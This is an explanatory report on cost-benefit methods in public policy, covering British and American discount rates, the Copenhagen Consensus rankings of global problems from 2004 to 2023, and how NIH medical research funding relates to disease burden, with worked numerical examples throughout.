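Officials then put money values on the effects. They use market prices where reliable ones exist. Otherwise they infer values from behaviour, such as how much more people pay for houses near a park. They use surveys only when they lack good evidence from behaviour. They leave out money already spent, because no decision can recover it. A fine paid to the government is a loss to the factory and an equal gain to the public, so it doesn't change the total. For deaths, the ministry uses a value of a statistical life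 of $10 million.

The standard British period for appraising a regulation is ten years, compared with 60 for roads and railways. At a discount rate of 3%, $1 a year for ten years is worth $8.53 today.

| | Large machines only | All machines | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths prevented a year | 7 | 10 | 3 |
| Benefit a year | $70 million | $100 million | $30 million |
| Present value of ten years' benefits | $597 million | $853 million | $256 million |
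| Cost, paid at the start | $200 million | $400 million | $200 million |
| Net benefit | $397 million | $453 million | $56 million |
| Benefit-cost ratio | 3.0 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

These totals don't show who gains and who pays, so officials report that separately. Workers gain safety and factory owners pay for the guards, though owners may pass on some of the cost through lower wages or higher prices.

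Sensitivity tests show how easily the result could change. At a discount rate of 7%, the net benefit of extending the rule to small machines falls from $56 million to $11 million. At 3%, the extension must prevent at least 2.3 deaths a year to repay its cost, and it is estimated to prevent 3. The result depends more on the value of a statistical life. At $2.4 million, the British transport value that Viscusi reported, neither version of the rule would be worth its cost.

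If the ministry trusts its central estimates, it should require guards on all machines. Extending the rule to all machines has a lower benefit-cost ratio than the rest of the rule, but its benefits still exceed its costs.

### Ratio and net benefit

The two measures give different results for the guards because a ratio does not reflect a project's size. Net benefit is the better guide for this rule, since factories pay for the guards and the ministry has no fixed sum to spend. When officials have a fixed budget, ratios help them choose the set of projects that produces the most benefit.

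Suppose project A costs $1 billion and has a benefit-cost ratio of 20, while project B costs $30 billion and has a ratio of 5. A returns $20 billion, a net benefit of $19 billion. B returns $150 billion, a net benefit of $120 billion. A government with $31 billion should fund both.

If the government has only $30 billion, its choice depends on whether it can fund part of B. If $29 billion buys 29/30 of B's benefits, A and most of B together return 20 + 145 = $165 billion, which beats B alone. But B may be a tunnel that is useless until it is finished. The government then has to choose between A and B. B returns far more, so it is the better choice unless the $29 billion left over after buying A could return more than $130 billion elsewhere, a ratio of about 4.5.

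Benefit-cost ratios also depend on whether the analyst counts a harm as a cost or subtracts it from the benefits. Suppose a road saves travel time worth $100 million, costs $50 million to build and causes noise valued at $20 million. The ratio is 100 / 70, or 1.4, if the noise counts as a cost, and 80 / 50, or 1.6, if it is subtracted from the benefits. The net benefit is $30 million either way.

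HM Treasury now tells officials not to reject a proposal because its benefit-cost ratio falls below a fixed number, and says that even a proposal with a ratio below one can be good value if it has large benefits that can't be priced. Officials may use ratios to compare ways of meeting the same objective, but not proposals with different objectives. According to HM Treasury's *Green Book Review 2025 One year on* (2026), regional leaders had argued for years that the Green Book held back investment outside London and the south-east, and the review found too much emphasis on ratios.

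The warning against thresholds is sensible, because few ratios are accurate enough to separate a project at 1.9 from one at 2.1. The ban on comparing different objectives is harder to defend as a way of setting priorities, because ministers still have to divide money between railways and hospitals, and without a common measure they will make the same comparison less openly. The Copenhagen Consensus ranks unlike proposals partly by their ratios, which the Treasury rules out.

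### Official discount rates

Official discount rates differ by enough to change the verdict on a measure that pays off in 50 years.

American rules on discount rates have changed twice since 2023. Under the 2003 text of Circular A-4, agencies were supposed to use rates of both 3% and 7%. In November 2023, OMB replaced these with a single rate of 2%, falling gradually to 1.1% for effects about 140 years away, as the National Law Review reported. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Within weeks of the January date, the Trump administration withdrew it and reinstated the 2003 text. In April 2025, OMB's director also restored the 1992 version of a separate circular on federal spending programmes (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

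Britain's rate came from a formula known as the Ramsey rule,

r = δ + μg + L,

where δ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth in consumption per person, and μ measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as people get richer. L was an allowance for catastrophes and other risks that might wipe out a project's benefits. With values of 0.5%, 2%, 1 and 1% for δ, g, μ and L, the rate was 0.5 + (1 × 2) + 1 = 3.5%. It fell to 3% for years 31 to 75 and 2.5% after that.

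Freeman and Groom's independent *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) recommended discount rates of 3% for the first 30 years, 2.5% up to year 75 and 2.25% up to year 125. They lowered expected growth to 1.5%, raised μ to 1.25 and subtracted 0.5 percentage points because the chance of a severe slump makes savings more valuable. That gives 0.5 + (1.25 × 1.5) − 0.5 = 1.875%. They rounded this to 2% after comparing it with government bond yields, expert opinion and other countries' rules, then added 1 percentage point because most public projects pay off least when the economy is weak.

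The government has since cut the headline rate to 3% and promised to review it every five years. It accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and another five in part, according to the University of York (2026).

The table applies each set of rates to a policy that costs $100 million today and brings a single benefit of $500 million in 50 years.

| Rates | Present value of the benefit | Worth $100 million? |
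|---|---|---|
| US 2003 text, higher rate (7%) | $17 million | No |
| US 2003 text, lower rate (3%) | $114 million | Yes |
| US 2023 text (2%) | $186 million | Yes |
| UK until 2026 (3.5%, then 3%) | $99 million | No |
| UK review's standard rates (3%, then 2.5%) | $126 million | Yes |
| UK review's rates for "social insurance" (1.5%, then 1%) | $262 million | Yes |

The 2003 American text therefore supports both verdicts, and an official can emphasise whichever rate suits the view they already hold. In Britain, the cut in the headline rate alone reverses the verdict. Even if the rate stayed at 3% after year 30, the benefit would be worth $114 million.

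Supporters of the 7% rate argue that a public project should earn at least what the same money would have earned in private business. Susan Dudley, who oversaw federal regulation under George W. Bush, told E&E News' *Trump’s 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp* that the 2023 changes had politicised regulatory analysis. But the British review found little support for a rate as high as 7%. Freeman and Groom also estimated a rate of roughly 4% for an average public project from financial markets. Their evidence is mostly British, so it does not settle the right American rate, but 7% would need its own strong justification.

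The "social insurance" discount rates are for projects that help most in a disaster, such as preparing for pandemics or preventing the largest terrorist attacks. Freeman and Groom argue that these projects should have a lower rate than a railway because an extra pound is worth more to people who have just become poorer. In the example, the lower rate roughly doubles the value of the benefit. Departments would have an incentive to describe ordinary projects as insurance, but under the review's proposal they would need the Treasury's consent to use the lower rate.

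The February 2026 Green Book discounts health effects at 1.5% a year, whereas NICE has used 3.5% for QALYs. A QALY gained 30 years from now counts as 0.64 of a present one at 1.5%, but only 0.36 at 3.5%. The same evidence could therefore make a vaccine programme look much better in a Treasury appraisal than in a NICE one.

### Break-even analysis

When officials can estimate a measure's cost but not its benefit, they can use break-even analysis, which means calculating how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost. NICE does this with its switching values. Security measures are a common case because nobody can count the attacks they prevent. HM Treasury treats effects on national security as generally impossible to price.

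Take an invented airport screening rule that costs $200 million a year. A successful attack would kill 300 people, which at $10 million each is a loss of $3 billion, and would cause another $2 billion of damage and disruption. The necessary reduction in the yearly chance of an attack is

cost / loss = $200 million / $5 billion = 4 percentage points,

so the rule repays its cost if it prevents one such attack every 25 years.

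If security officials think the chance of an attack without the rule is 5% a year, the rule would have to remove four-fifths of the risk to cover its cost, which is a lot to expect from one measure. If they think the chance is 2%, the committee can reject the rule without knowing how well it works, because even a perfectly effective rule wouldn't cover its cost.

The answer depends heavily on the size of the attack the analyst assumes. If the loss were $100 billion, the rule would need to prevent only one attack in 500 years, and hardly anyone could show that it wouldn't. An agency that wants its rule approved can therefore choose a frightening scenario and report that the rule needs to prevent very few attacks. A fair analysis should include attacks of several sizes and give at least a rough probability for each.

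### Benefits that depend on income

Richer people can pay more for the same benefit, so a method based on willingness to pay may favour them. A government can avoid this problem for deaths within its country by using one value of a statistical life for the whole population, as US transport officials do. The problem remains for property, travel time and most other benefits.

One reply is to give more weight to money that goes to poorer people. HM Treasury calculates the weight as

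(national median income / group's median income)^1.3.

A group with half the national median income gets a weight of 2^1.3, or about 2.5, and a group with twice the median gets about 0.4. Suppose one flood barrier would save £10 million of property for the poorer group and another would save £20 million for the richer group. Weighting reverses their order, because the first is then worth about £25 million and the second about £8 million.

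The exponent reflects a judgement about how quickly the value of extra money falls as income rises. Freeman and Groom consider exponents from 1 to 1.5 plausible, which would give the poorer group a weight between 2 and 2.8. They recommend an exponent of 1.25. Treasury rules require officials to show the unweighted figures too, so readers can see how much the weights affect the result. Freeman and Groom report that departments use the weights inconsistently.

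The weights must apply to losses as well as gains, as with extra weight for severe illness, so they cancel out if residents of the poorer area pay for their own barrier through local taxes. Some economists object to any weighting because taxes and welfare payments can help poor people more cheaply than a badly placed barrier. This is a good argument if the government will make those payments, but a flood barrier may be the only help available.

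### Benefits without a price

Some losses, such as the extinction of a species or damage to a historic site, have no believable price. Leaving them out of the total effectively prices them at zero. To avoid this, the Treasury uses a summary table that lists unpriced effects beside the money totals, along with the risks, the cost to the public sector and the effects on different groups.

Separate reporting makes these losses visible, but it also lets a minister defend almost any bad project by saying that its unpriced benefits are large enough. Break-even analysis also helps here. If a bridge costs £100 million and its priced benefits are £80 million, its supporters have to argue that the unpriced benefits are worth at least £20 million. They may be right, but this is a specific claim that others can dispute.

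The calculation works badly for losses that no amount of money could replace. Freeman and Groom advise against using the discount rate to deal with irreversible losses such as extinction. They prefer methods that include the value of keeping options open. A health service, for example, may gain by waiting for a trial before it buys equipment it can't resell.

### Optimistic forecasts

A project's forecasts often come from officials and contractors who want it to go ahead. HM Treasury says the evidence shows that projects tend to cost more, take longer and deliver less than their appraisals predicted. Officials must therefore adjust their estimates at the start, using the average errors in forecasts for similar projects.

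Suppose a planned road is forecast to cost £100 million and produce benefits worth £150 million, a benefit-cost ratio of 1.5. If comparable roads cost 25% more than forecast and produced 10% less benefit, the corrected figures are £125 million and £135 million, and the ratio falls to 1.08. If those roads had produced 20% less benefit than forecast, the ratio would fall below 1 and the road would not be worth building.

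The correction is only as reliable as the set of past projects it is based on. It suits roads, because governments have built many of them and can check what happened. A new kind of programme has no close comparisons, and its supporters may choose past projects that make it look good. Officials may also reduce the correction as they identify and prevent particular risks. This is reasonable in principle, but it lets the people who made the optimistic forecast decide how much of the correction to remove. An outside reviewer should probably decide this for large projects.

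The Treasury's discount rate included an optimistic growth forecast of 2%, the average for 1949 to 1999. Over the past 50 years, consumption per person has grown by closer to 1.5% a year. In the old formula, that correction alone would have lowered the rate from 3.5% to 3%. Unlike most optimistic forecasts, this one made every long-term project look worse, because it assumed that the people who would benefit would be richer than now seems likely.

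## Ranking global problems with a panel of economists

The Copenhagen Consensus compares unlike problems by their benefit-cost ratios, which the Treasury tells British officials not to do. Bjørn Lomborg, the Dane who wrote *The Skeptical Environmentalist*, set up the project in 2002–03 to see whether economists could agree on which of the world's problems to spend money on first. He had no money to distribute. According to Stokey, who sat on the panel, the project aimed to show that such a ranking was possible, and it would count as a success if the economists agreed.

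### From 33 problems to 17 ranked proposals

The 2004 round began with a list of 33 global problems, which the project cut to ten, as Mainelli (2006) describes in *The Copenhagen conundrum*. For each of the ten, a specialist wrote a "challenge paper" that proposed several measures and, where possible, estimated their costs and benefits. Two other specialists wrote critical comments on it. The panel's eight economists, three of them Nobel laureates, had to decide how best to spend an extra $50 billion over five years. They read all 30 papers and met in Copenhagen for five days, where they heard the specialists for three hours each morning and three each afternoon.

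Each panel member then adjusted the papers' ratios for anything the papers seemed to have omitted or misvalued, and wrote a personal ranking. The project combined these rankings into a group list. According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Setting Global Priorities*, the panel started with 38 proposals, dropped 21 because they lacked enough detail to assess, and ranked the other 17.

| Proposal | Ratio in the challenge paper | Panel's place |
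|---|---|---|
| Control of HIV/AIDS | 43 | 1 |
| Vitamin and mineral supplements (micronutrients) | 36 | 2 |
| Freer trade | 24 | 3 |
| Control of malaria | 39 | 4 |
| New farm technologies | 15 | 5 |
| Small-scale water equipment for farmers | 7 | 6 |
| Community water supply and sanitation | 5 | 7 |
| Research on growing food with less water | 15–20 | 8 |
| Global tax on greenhouse gas emissions | 2.1 undiscounted, 0.3 at 3% | Bottom three |
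| Bonds in emerging-market currencies | 214 | Unranked |

The HIV programme would cost $27 billion, the micronutrient programme $12 billion and the malaria programme $13 billion. Together they would slightly exceed the budget. Freer trade needs political support rather than money.

The panel departed from the ratios in several places, sometimes for good reasons. The ratio of 5 for water and sanitation left out the lives saved from diarrhoea, which helps explain why that proposal ranked above research, whose ratio was at least three times as high. Ranking by ratio alone would have put the bonds first. They were meant to protect poorer countries from financial crises, but nobody had tried them. Stokey thought their true ratio could be zero, and asked why private investors had not already created them if they were so valuable. But some members made their adjustments only implicitly, so a reader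 cannot see how large each adjustment was or dispute it.

The value placed on a life also affected the ranking. Many of the challenge papers valued a year of life at one year's income, usually about $1,000 in poor countries. The panel thought this far too low and used five times as much. At a 5% discount rate, this raised the value of a life from $20,000 to 5 × $1,000 / 0.05 = $100,000. If saved lives were the only benefit of malaria control, its benefit-cost ratio would rise from 39 to 195. Stokey attributes much of the agreement at the top of the list to the panel's shared view of the value of life.

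### Why climate came last

The panel considered three climate proposals: a global emissions tax, the Kyoto Protocol, and a much stricter version of Kyoto. Whether their benefits exceeded their costs depended on the discount rate. Without discounting, their benefit-cost ratios were 2.1, 1.8 and 3.8. At 3% they fell to 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, and at the panel's usual 5% they would be lower still.

Jeffrey Sachs, an economist who then directed Columbia University's Earth Institute, objected in *Seeking a global solution* (2004) that the panel had called the tax a bad investment although William Cline's challenge paper gave it a ratio of about 2 to 1. He did not mention that, according to Stokey, this ratio involved no discounting. Panel members who discounted at 5% had a consistent reason to reject the tax. But 5% may be too high for damage a century away, for which Freeman and Groom recommend 2.25%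 in Britain.

Sachs has a stronger case on the choice of proposals. Both critics of Cline's paper wanted early limits on emissions that would tighten gradually, and one proposed a low tax that would rise over time. The panel was interested but did not rank the idea because it had not examined it in detail. Sachs argues that if the panel had had more time, the headline might have been that it supported a carbon tax. Stokey confirms that research on cheaper ways to cut emissions would have had "a more sympathetic hearing". The panel's last-place ranking applied to three expensive proposals, not to every way of addressing climate change.

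In 2012 the project offered different climate options, some of which did better. Research on geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight) came 12th of 30, and green energy research came 17th. That year's papers also show how much the estimated return depends on the exact form of a proposal. Lomborg's introduction to *Global Problems, Smart Solutions* (2013) reports estimates by the economist Richard Tol that a carbon tax of $1.80 a ton would return $1.50 to $9 per dollar, while one of $250 would return 2 to 12 cents. The panel ranked neither but called a low, gradually rising tax sensible.

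Education had the same difficulty in 2004. Its challenge paper expressed doubt that more money would improve schools, and its only serious proposal was "systemic reform", for which it gave no figures. One commentator suggested abolishing primary school fees, as Uganda had done. In Stokey's rough calculation, an extra year of schooling costs $45 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $900, a benefit-cost ratio of 20. Only four of the ranked proposals in the table clearly exceed that ratio, yet none of the 17 proposals the panel ranked was for education. In 2012 a different author supplied estimates for paying poor families to keep their children in school, and the panel ranked that proposal 13th.

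### The budget, the panel and the five days

Sachs also thought that the $50 billion limit biased the ranking towards small, cheap schemes. The limit came to $10 billion a year, or 0.03% of rich countries' income, but those countries had already endorsed an aid target that would add about $140 billion a year. According to Mainelli, Lomborg thinks the amount makes little difference because a larger budget would let the panel fund more of the list.

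The size of the budget doesn't affect a ranking by benefit-cost ratio if each proposal's ratio stays the same at any scale and the panel can fund part of a proposal. Neither condition holds in general. Robert Mundell, who sat on the 2008 and 2012 panels, wrote that the budget's size affects the results because returns rise or fall with scale. He called $75 billion over four years a drop in the bucket for a project such as lowering global temperatures. One proposal in 2012 was a daily pill to prevent heart attacks, which would return about $4 per dollar but cost $32 billion a year. The panel had $18.75 billion a year to allocate, so it could not have funded the full programme even if it had ranked it first.

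Separate rankings can also mislead when one measure depends on another. Anne Mills, who wrote the challenge paper on disease, warned that HIV and malaria control would succeed only with stronger health services. The panel rated the two disease programmes "very good" and basic health services "fair". As an invented example, suppose a region has no clinics. A malaria programme costs $10 million and returns $390 million if clinics exist, but nothing without them. Clinics cost $100 million and return $390 million on their own. Ranked separately, the malaria programme has a benefit-cost ratio of 39 and the clinics have a ratio of 3.9. But funding the malaria programme alone achieves nothing, while funding both returns $780 million for $110 million, a ratio of about 7. Sachs's objection is convincing here, and it applies to any list whose entries are ranked as if they were independent.

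He also criticised the panel's expertise. It included no natural scientists or public-health specialists, and nine of the ten challenge papers had economists as authors. By his count, the panel had five days to consider 32 proposals. Stokey's timetable puts those five days at 30 hours, or less than an hour per proposal. A World Health Organization commission that Sachs had chaired brought together more than 100 specialists for two years to study health alone.

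Stokey replies that better figures would change some rankings, but that the gaps between some proposals were so large that reversals were unlikely. This is a reasonable defence of putting malaria control above water pumps, but it is weaker for the middle of the list, where modest corrections could reorder several proposals. Adding specialists would improve the estimates, but they may favour their own fields, a problem that a panel of outsiders partly avoids.

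### What changed in 2008 and 2012

The 2008 panel had a larger hypothetical budget, $75 billion over four years. Five of its eight members had served in 2004, according to the lists in *Expert Panel Ranking* (2004) and *Expert panel ranking* (2009). Terrorism, air pollution and the position of women replaced financial instability, corruption and migration among the ten challenges. Micronutrients moved from second place to first in the ranking.

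Reason's *The Top Ten Solutions to the World's Biggest Problems* reports that HIV/AIDS fell from 1st to 19th. Project Syndicate's *Doing Good Efficiently* attributes the fall to progress since 2004. The next dollar would achieve less if other donors were already paying for the cheapest prevention. But a fall of 18 places in four years is large, and the three new panel members or a different set of HIV proposals may also have contributed.

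All five members of the 2012 panel had also served in 2008, so the changes between those rounds were not due to new members, but the options had changed again. Lomborg (2013), in *How to Spend $75 Billion to Make the World a Better Place*, gives the full list, with a bundle of micronutrients, extra food, deworming and advice to parents, all aimed at child nutrition, in first place. Thomas Schelling, who sat on all three panels, said the bundle ranked high partly because its measures shared the cost of delivery. Tuberculosis treatment came fifth, although the panel noted that its estimated benefits had fallen since 2008.

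Freer trade had come third in 2004, but the 2012 panel left it unranked, even though it cited benefits of at least $12 trillion from a world trade agreement and costs of less than $400 billion. The panel excluded trade because the obstacles were political rather than financial. That had also been true in 2004, so trade dropped out because the panel applied a different rule. The 2012 panel gave a similar reason for excluding conflict prevention, which had an estimated benefit-cost ratio of at least 11.

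### How five rankings became one

The 2012 panel published its members' individual rankings. The table shows how four of the five members, all except Stokey, ranked selected proposals, along with the ratios estimated for the round.

| Proposal | Benefit per dollar | Kydland | Mundell | Schelling | Smith | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child nutrition bundle | At least $30 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
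| Malaria drug subsidy | $35 | 7 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Geoengineering research | About $1,000 | 1 | 13 | 15 | 12 | 12 |
| Boreholes and hand pumps | Under $3.40 | 16 | 25 | 13 | 15 | 16 |
| Green energy research | $3–$11 | 17 | 8 | 20 | 24 | 17 |
| Family planning | $90–$150 | 5 | 14 | 17 | 28 | 18 |
| Latrine-emptying services | $23–$46 | 3 | 27 | 18 | 23 | 21 |
| Tobacco taxes | $40 | 27 | 24 | 9 | 14 | 22 |

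The budget ran out after the 16th-ranked measure. *A few comments to "Copenhagen Consensus 2012"* objects that the panel funded boreholes but not family planning or green energy research, which had higher benefit-cost ratios. Kaare Fog made the same complaint in a reader comment on Project Syndicate's website. The panel said it had also considered the quality of the estimates, the institutions a measure would need, and humanitarian urgency. It gave specific reasons for some low rankings. For example, it doubted that governments could protect all dense forests for 30 years, and noted that the Gates Foundation was already paying for early work on a new kind of toilet.

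In its notes, the panel wrote only that family planning is important and should start with the households that are easiest to reach. Finn Kydland, who ranked it fifth, acknowledged that the estimates were very uncertain and that members allowed for this to different degrees. The uncertainty may well justify ranking family planning below malaria, but a reader can't tell why it justifies ranking it below boreholes. If members had published their own adjusted ratios, others could have judged their reasons.

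The panel ranked each proposal by the median, or middle, of its five members' individual ranks. For family planning, the four ranks in the table are 5, 14, 17 and 28, so the median must lie between 14 and 17 whatever rank Stokey chose. Using the median prevents one unusual vote from moving the result far, but it also limits the effect of strong opinions. Kydland pointed out that ranking the latrine service third had no more effect than ranking it 20th would have had.

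In their individual lists, all four members put child nutrition, malaria drugs, immunisation and deworming in the top nine, but they mostly disagreed further down. The latrine service ranges from 3rd to 27th, and better surgical care from 3rd to 23rd. The single published list doesn't show this disagreement, which a donor needs to know about when deciding what to fund after the first few items.

Mundell claimed that the panel had set each programme's budget so that the last dollar spent on each earned the same return. That would be the correct method, but there is little sign of it in the published budget. For salt reduction, heart attack drugs, hepatitis B vaccine and malaria drugs, the panel allocated roughly the amounts requested in the proposals. Equalising the returns would have required estimating how the benefit of each extra dollar falls as a programme grows.

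### The 2023 list

For its 2023 project, the Copenhagen Consensus Center recommended twelve policies for the poorer half of the world without ranking them. *Save 4.2 Million Lives and Generate $1.1 Trillion in Economic Benefits* (Lomborg 2023) estimates that the policies would save 4.2 million lives a year. They would cost an average of $41 billion a year until 2030, including about $6 billion in people's time and other non-financial costs. The benefits, including the value of the lives saved, would be $2.1 trillion a year, an average of $52 per dollar spent.

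The project replaced the week of hearings with about two years of work, in which specialist economists assessed each policy and outside reviewers checked their papers. This meets part of Sachs's criticism. But the ranking decision now came earlier, when the project chose which policies to study. It looked for policies that would return at least $15 per dollar, starting with those that had passed this test in 2014–15 and adding candidates from new research and its advisers. It dropped the expansion of mobile phone coverage, which had returned $17 in 2015, because most countries now have good coverage. Lomborg says the twelve are probably the best policies available, or nearly so. Whether he is right depends on how good the search was, since nobody calculated returns for the policies it missed.

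Some items on the list do not meet the standard. One of the nutrition measures returns $7.50 per dollar. More trade returns $95 per dollar for the poorer half of the world but only $11 for the world as a whole, because nearly all the costs fall on rich countries. It meets the standard only if the analyst leaves those countries out.

The project also discounted at 8%, partly because governments and development banks outside the rich world use an average of 8.9%. Lomborg notes that a lower rate would have raised the ratios of all twelve policies. It could also have added others to the list. At 8%, a policy whose only benefit arrives in 50 years must return about 700 times its cost to reach a ratio of 15. Climate policy is not among the twelve, and it would be very hard for any measure against a distant danger to qualify.

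### AI and extinction risks

None of the ten challenges in 2004, 2008 or 2012 concerned AI, nor did any of the twelve policies in 2023. No challenge was devoted to human extinction. The closest was probably the strictest climate proposal of 2004, which assumed that doubling greenhouse gases would warm the planet by 9.3°C rather than the usual estimate of 1.5 to 4.5°C. The panel ranked it near the bottom, with the other two climate proposals.

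No panel compared AI with other problems, so its absence from these lists is not evidence about its priority. A proposal on AI would also have been hard to rank. In 2004 the panel set aside more than half the proposals for lack of detail, including most of those on corruption and conflict, where earlier research offered little evidence on costs and effects. The 2012 panel warned that some of the proposals it left unranked might prove valuable after further study.

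### Effects on spending

The main evidence that the rankings changed any budgets comes from the project itself. Lomborg says that Denmark spent millions more on HIV/AIDS after the 2004 result and that micronutrient programmes received more money after 2008. He also quotes a 2006 World Bank nutrition strategy that cites the project's findings. In his 2023 article, he adds that the project's work was part of the reasoning for a $4.15 billion increase in nutrition funding in 2013, and that it directly caused Haiti's president to back adding nutrients to wheat flour in 2017.

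The World Bank's citation shows that officials read the research, but they might have spent as much without it. Donors had their own reasons to fund HIV and nutrition programmes, and the panel chose measures whose benefits were already fairly well known. The evidence would be stronger if a donor had published its spending plans before the ranking and then moved money to a proposal it had previously neglected.

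## Dividing a research budget among problems

The 2012 Copenhagen panel ranked research on geoengineering and green energy alongside vaccines and hand pumps, although nobody could know what the research would find. Research funders face this uncertainty with almost everything they fund. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) is the world's largest public funder of medical research. Congress sets a separate budget for each of the NIH's 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a group of diseases or a part of the body. Congress and the NIH therefore have to divide money among diseases years before anyone can tell which studies were worth funding.

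### Funding diseases in proportion to their burden

The simplest method is the burden rule, which divides the research budget among diseases in proportion to the harm each causes, usually measured in DALYs. A disease that causes 10% of the DALYs gets 10% of the money, whether or not it has famous patients or a well-organised charity.

Congress and the public complained in the mid-1990s that NIH spending did not reflect disease burden. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) compares NIH funding for 29 common conditions in 2006 with their burden in 2004 to check whether the match had improved. The last column of the table, calculated for this report, shows how the $11.9 billion spent on those conditions would be divided under the burden rule.

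| Condition | DALYs | NIH funding | Funding under the burden rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | 4,564,000 | $335 million | $1,980 million |
| Injuries | 4,484,000 | $355 million | $1,940 million |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 3,048,000 | $398 million | $1,320 million |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 1,647,000 | $67 million | $710 million |
| Diabetes | 1,473,000 | $1,038 million | $640 million |
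| AIDS | 583,000 | $2,902 million | $250 million |
| Tuberculosis | 10,000 | $150 million | $4 million |

AIDS received about $5,000 in research funding per disability-adjusted life year (DALY), and depression received $73. Tuberculosis received even more per DALY than AIDS, but these figures count only the burden on North American patients, and most people with tuberculosis live elsewhere. A funder has to decide whose burden to count before it can divide its budget by disease burden.

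Gillum and colleagues then fitted a line through all 29 conditions, using logarithms so that a few very large budgets would not dominate the result. On average, a condition with twice the DALYs of another received 37% more funding, whereas under the burden rule it would have received 100% more. Burden accounted for 33% of the variation in funding, compared with 39% in an earlier study of 1996 budgets.

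When these researchers call a disease overfunded, they usually mean that it gets more money than the fitted line predicts, and that line describes how the NIH already allocates money. Whether a disease counts as overfunded can also depend on which line is used. Perinatal conditions received $297 million more than this line predicts, but $194 million less than a second model predicts, in which a disease with no burden gets no money.

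The amount that charities raised for a disease also helped predict its funding. Burden and charity income together accounted for 41% of the variation in funding. Lobbying may explain the link with charity income, but donors and the NIH could also be responding to the same needs.

### Why the tests disagree

*Allocation of National Institutes of Health Funding by Disease Category* (Ballreich, Gross and colleagues, 2021) compared the burden and funding of 46 diseases in 2008 and 2019. Burden alone accounted for 29% of the variation in 2019 funding, while 2008 funding accounted for 88%. Once past funding was included, burden did not explain a statistically significant amount of the remaining variation. Drug use disorders rose from 3.5% to 5.5% of all disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) over the period, but their inflation-adjusted funding rose by only 25%.

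This is good evidence that budgets change slowly, but it does not show that burden has no influence. Past funding partly reflects past burden, so controlling for past funding hides any effect that burden had when the NIH first set the budgets. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a moderate response to changes in burden.

In *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, Carter and Gevorkian (2025) found a much weaker relationship across 27 conditions between 1994 and 2019. Burden accounted for almost none of the variation in funding when HIV/AIDS was included, and DALYs accounted for 13% on average when it was excluded.

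Much of the difference probably arises because Carter and Gevorkian compared each disease's percentage share of funding with its share of burden, while Gillum's and Ballreich's teams used logarithms. In the 2006 figures, AIDS had 24% of the money and 2% of the DALYs. One such outlier can hide a pattern among the other diseases in a comparison of shares, but it matters much less on a logarithmic scale. Nimgaonkar, Mughal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*, also used logarithms and got 31% for 38 disease categories in 2017, close to the other two results. Logarithms show whether diseases with more burden tend to get more money. The NIH clearly does not follow the burden rule, which is better tested by comparing shares.

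Sampat, Buterbaugh and Perl (2013) reached a more favourable conclusion, finding a strong, statistically significant relationship between NIH funding for 107 diseases in 2008 and the deaths and hospital stays those diseases caused. But a significant relationship can still leave most of the variation unexplained, as in Gillum's study, and a relationship is easier to detect among 107 diseases than among 29.

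Sampat's team also used the consistent system for assigning grants to diseases that the NIH introduced in 2008. *Assessment of Prevention Research Measuring Leading Risk Factors and Causes of Mortality* notes that the earliest studies lacked it. The new system is probably not the main explanation, because Gillum and colleagues tried it and found a slightly weaker relationship between funding and burden.

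Sampat and colleagues found some evidence that grants for clinical trials follow disease burden more closely than other grants do. That seems sensible, since a trial usually tests a treatment for one disease, whereas a study of how cells divide might help with several diseases or none.

### Where proportional funding goes wrong

The NIH could match its spending perfectly to disease burden and still spend its money poorly. Suppose one disease causes 10 million DALYs a year, another causes 1 million, and the funder has another $100 million to spend. If spent on the larger disease, the money has a 1% chance of producing a treatment that averts a tenth of the burden, an expected gain of 0.01 × 1 million = 10,000 DALYs a year. Scientists have just found a promising drug target for the smaller disease, so the money has a 20% chance of averting three-tenths of its burden, an expected gain of 0.2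 × 300,000 = 60,000 DALYs a year. The funder should choose the smaller disease, although the burden rule would give it only a tenth as much as the larger one.

However, scientific opportunity cannot easily explain the NIH's actual budgets. Their stability would imply that diseases kept the same ranking by chance of a breakthrough for 11 or more years, which Ballreich and colleagues doubt. They think the main reason for the stability may be that scientists and institutions have built up expertise in particular diseases and argue for keeping the money there. Some of this stability is useful, because a heart laboratory cannot become a good depression laboratory in a year. But it can also keep money in a field after the best opportunities have gone.

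Research budgets can grow quickly when Congress insists. NIH funding for Alzheimer's disease and other dementias rose from $530 million in 2008 to $2.4 billion in 2019, after adjusting for inflation, while these diseases' share of US DALYs stayed at 1.8%. According to Carter and Gevorkian, the sudden growth overburdened NIH staff, and some researchers added references to Alzheimer's to barely related grants. The share of DALYs alone can't show whether the increase was a mistake, since dementia may have been neglected before. But a field with too few trained researchers will get less from additional funding than it got from its initial funding.

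Returns can diminish within a laboratory too. Wahls (2018), in *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding*, cites NIH data in which the scientific return peaks at about $400,000 of annual support per lead researcher, and proposes a cap on each researcher's funding. The data support spreading money among more researchers, but they don't show which diseases those researchers should study.

Under a strict burden rule, smallpox research would also get no money, because burden estimates include only harm that has already occurred. Smallpox causes no DALYs now but could cause a great many if someone released the virus.

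### Discoveries that help other fields

The burden rule assumes that money for cancer research produces benefits for cancer patients. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) tested how far this is true by measuring how NIH grants between 1980 and 2005 affected company patents up to 2012.

A simple comparison would mislead, because the NIH may put more money into fields that already look promising. The researchers therefore used the NIH's funding rules, under which a committee of scientists scored each application and each institute funded the applications assigned to it in rank order until its money ran out. The last application funded marked the institute's "payline". Applications just above and just below the payline were probably of similar quality, so chance largely decided which ones received grants.

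Suppose a research area, such as cell signalling in cancer, has ten applications close to the payline. About five should succeed. If seven do, and the grants average $1.6 million each, the two extra grants give the area a windfall of $3.2 million that its scientific promise does not explain. Azoulay and colleagues calculated such windfalls for thousands of combinations of disease, scientific method and year, and used them to estimate how funding affected the number of company patents that drew on related research.

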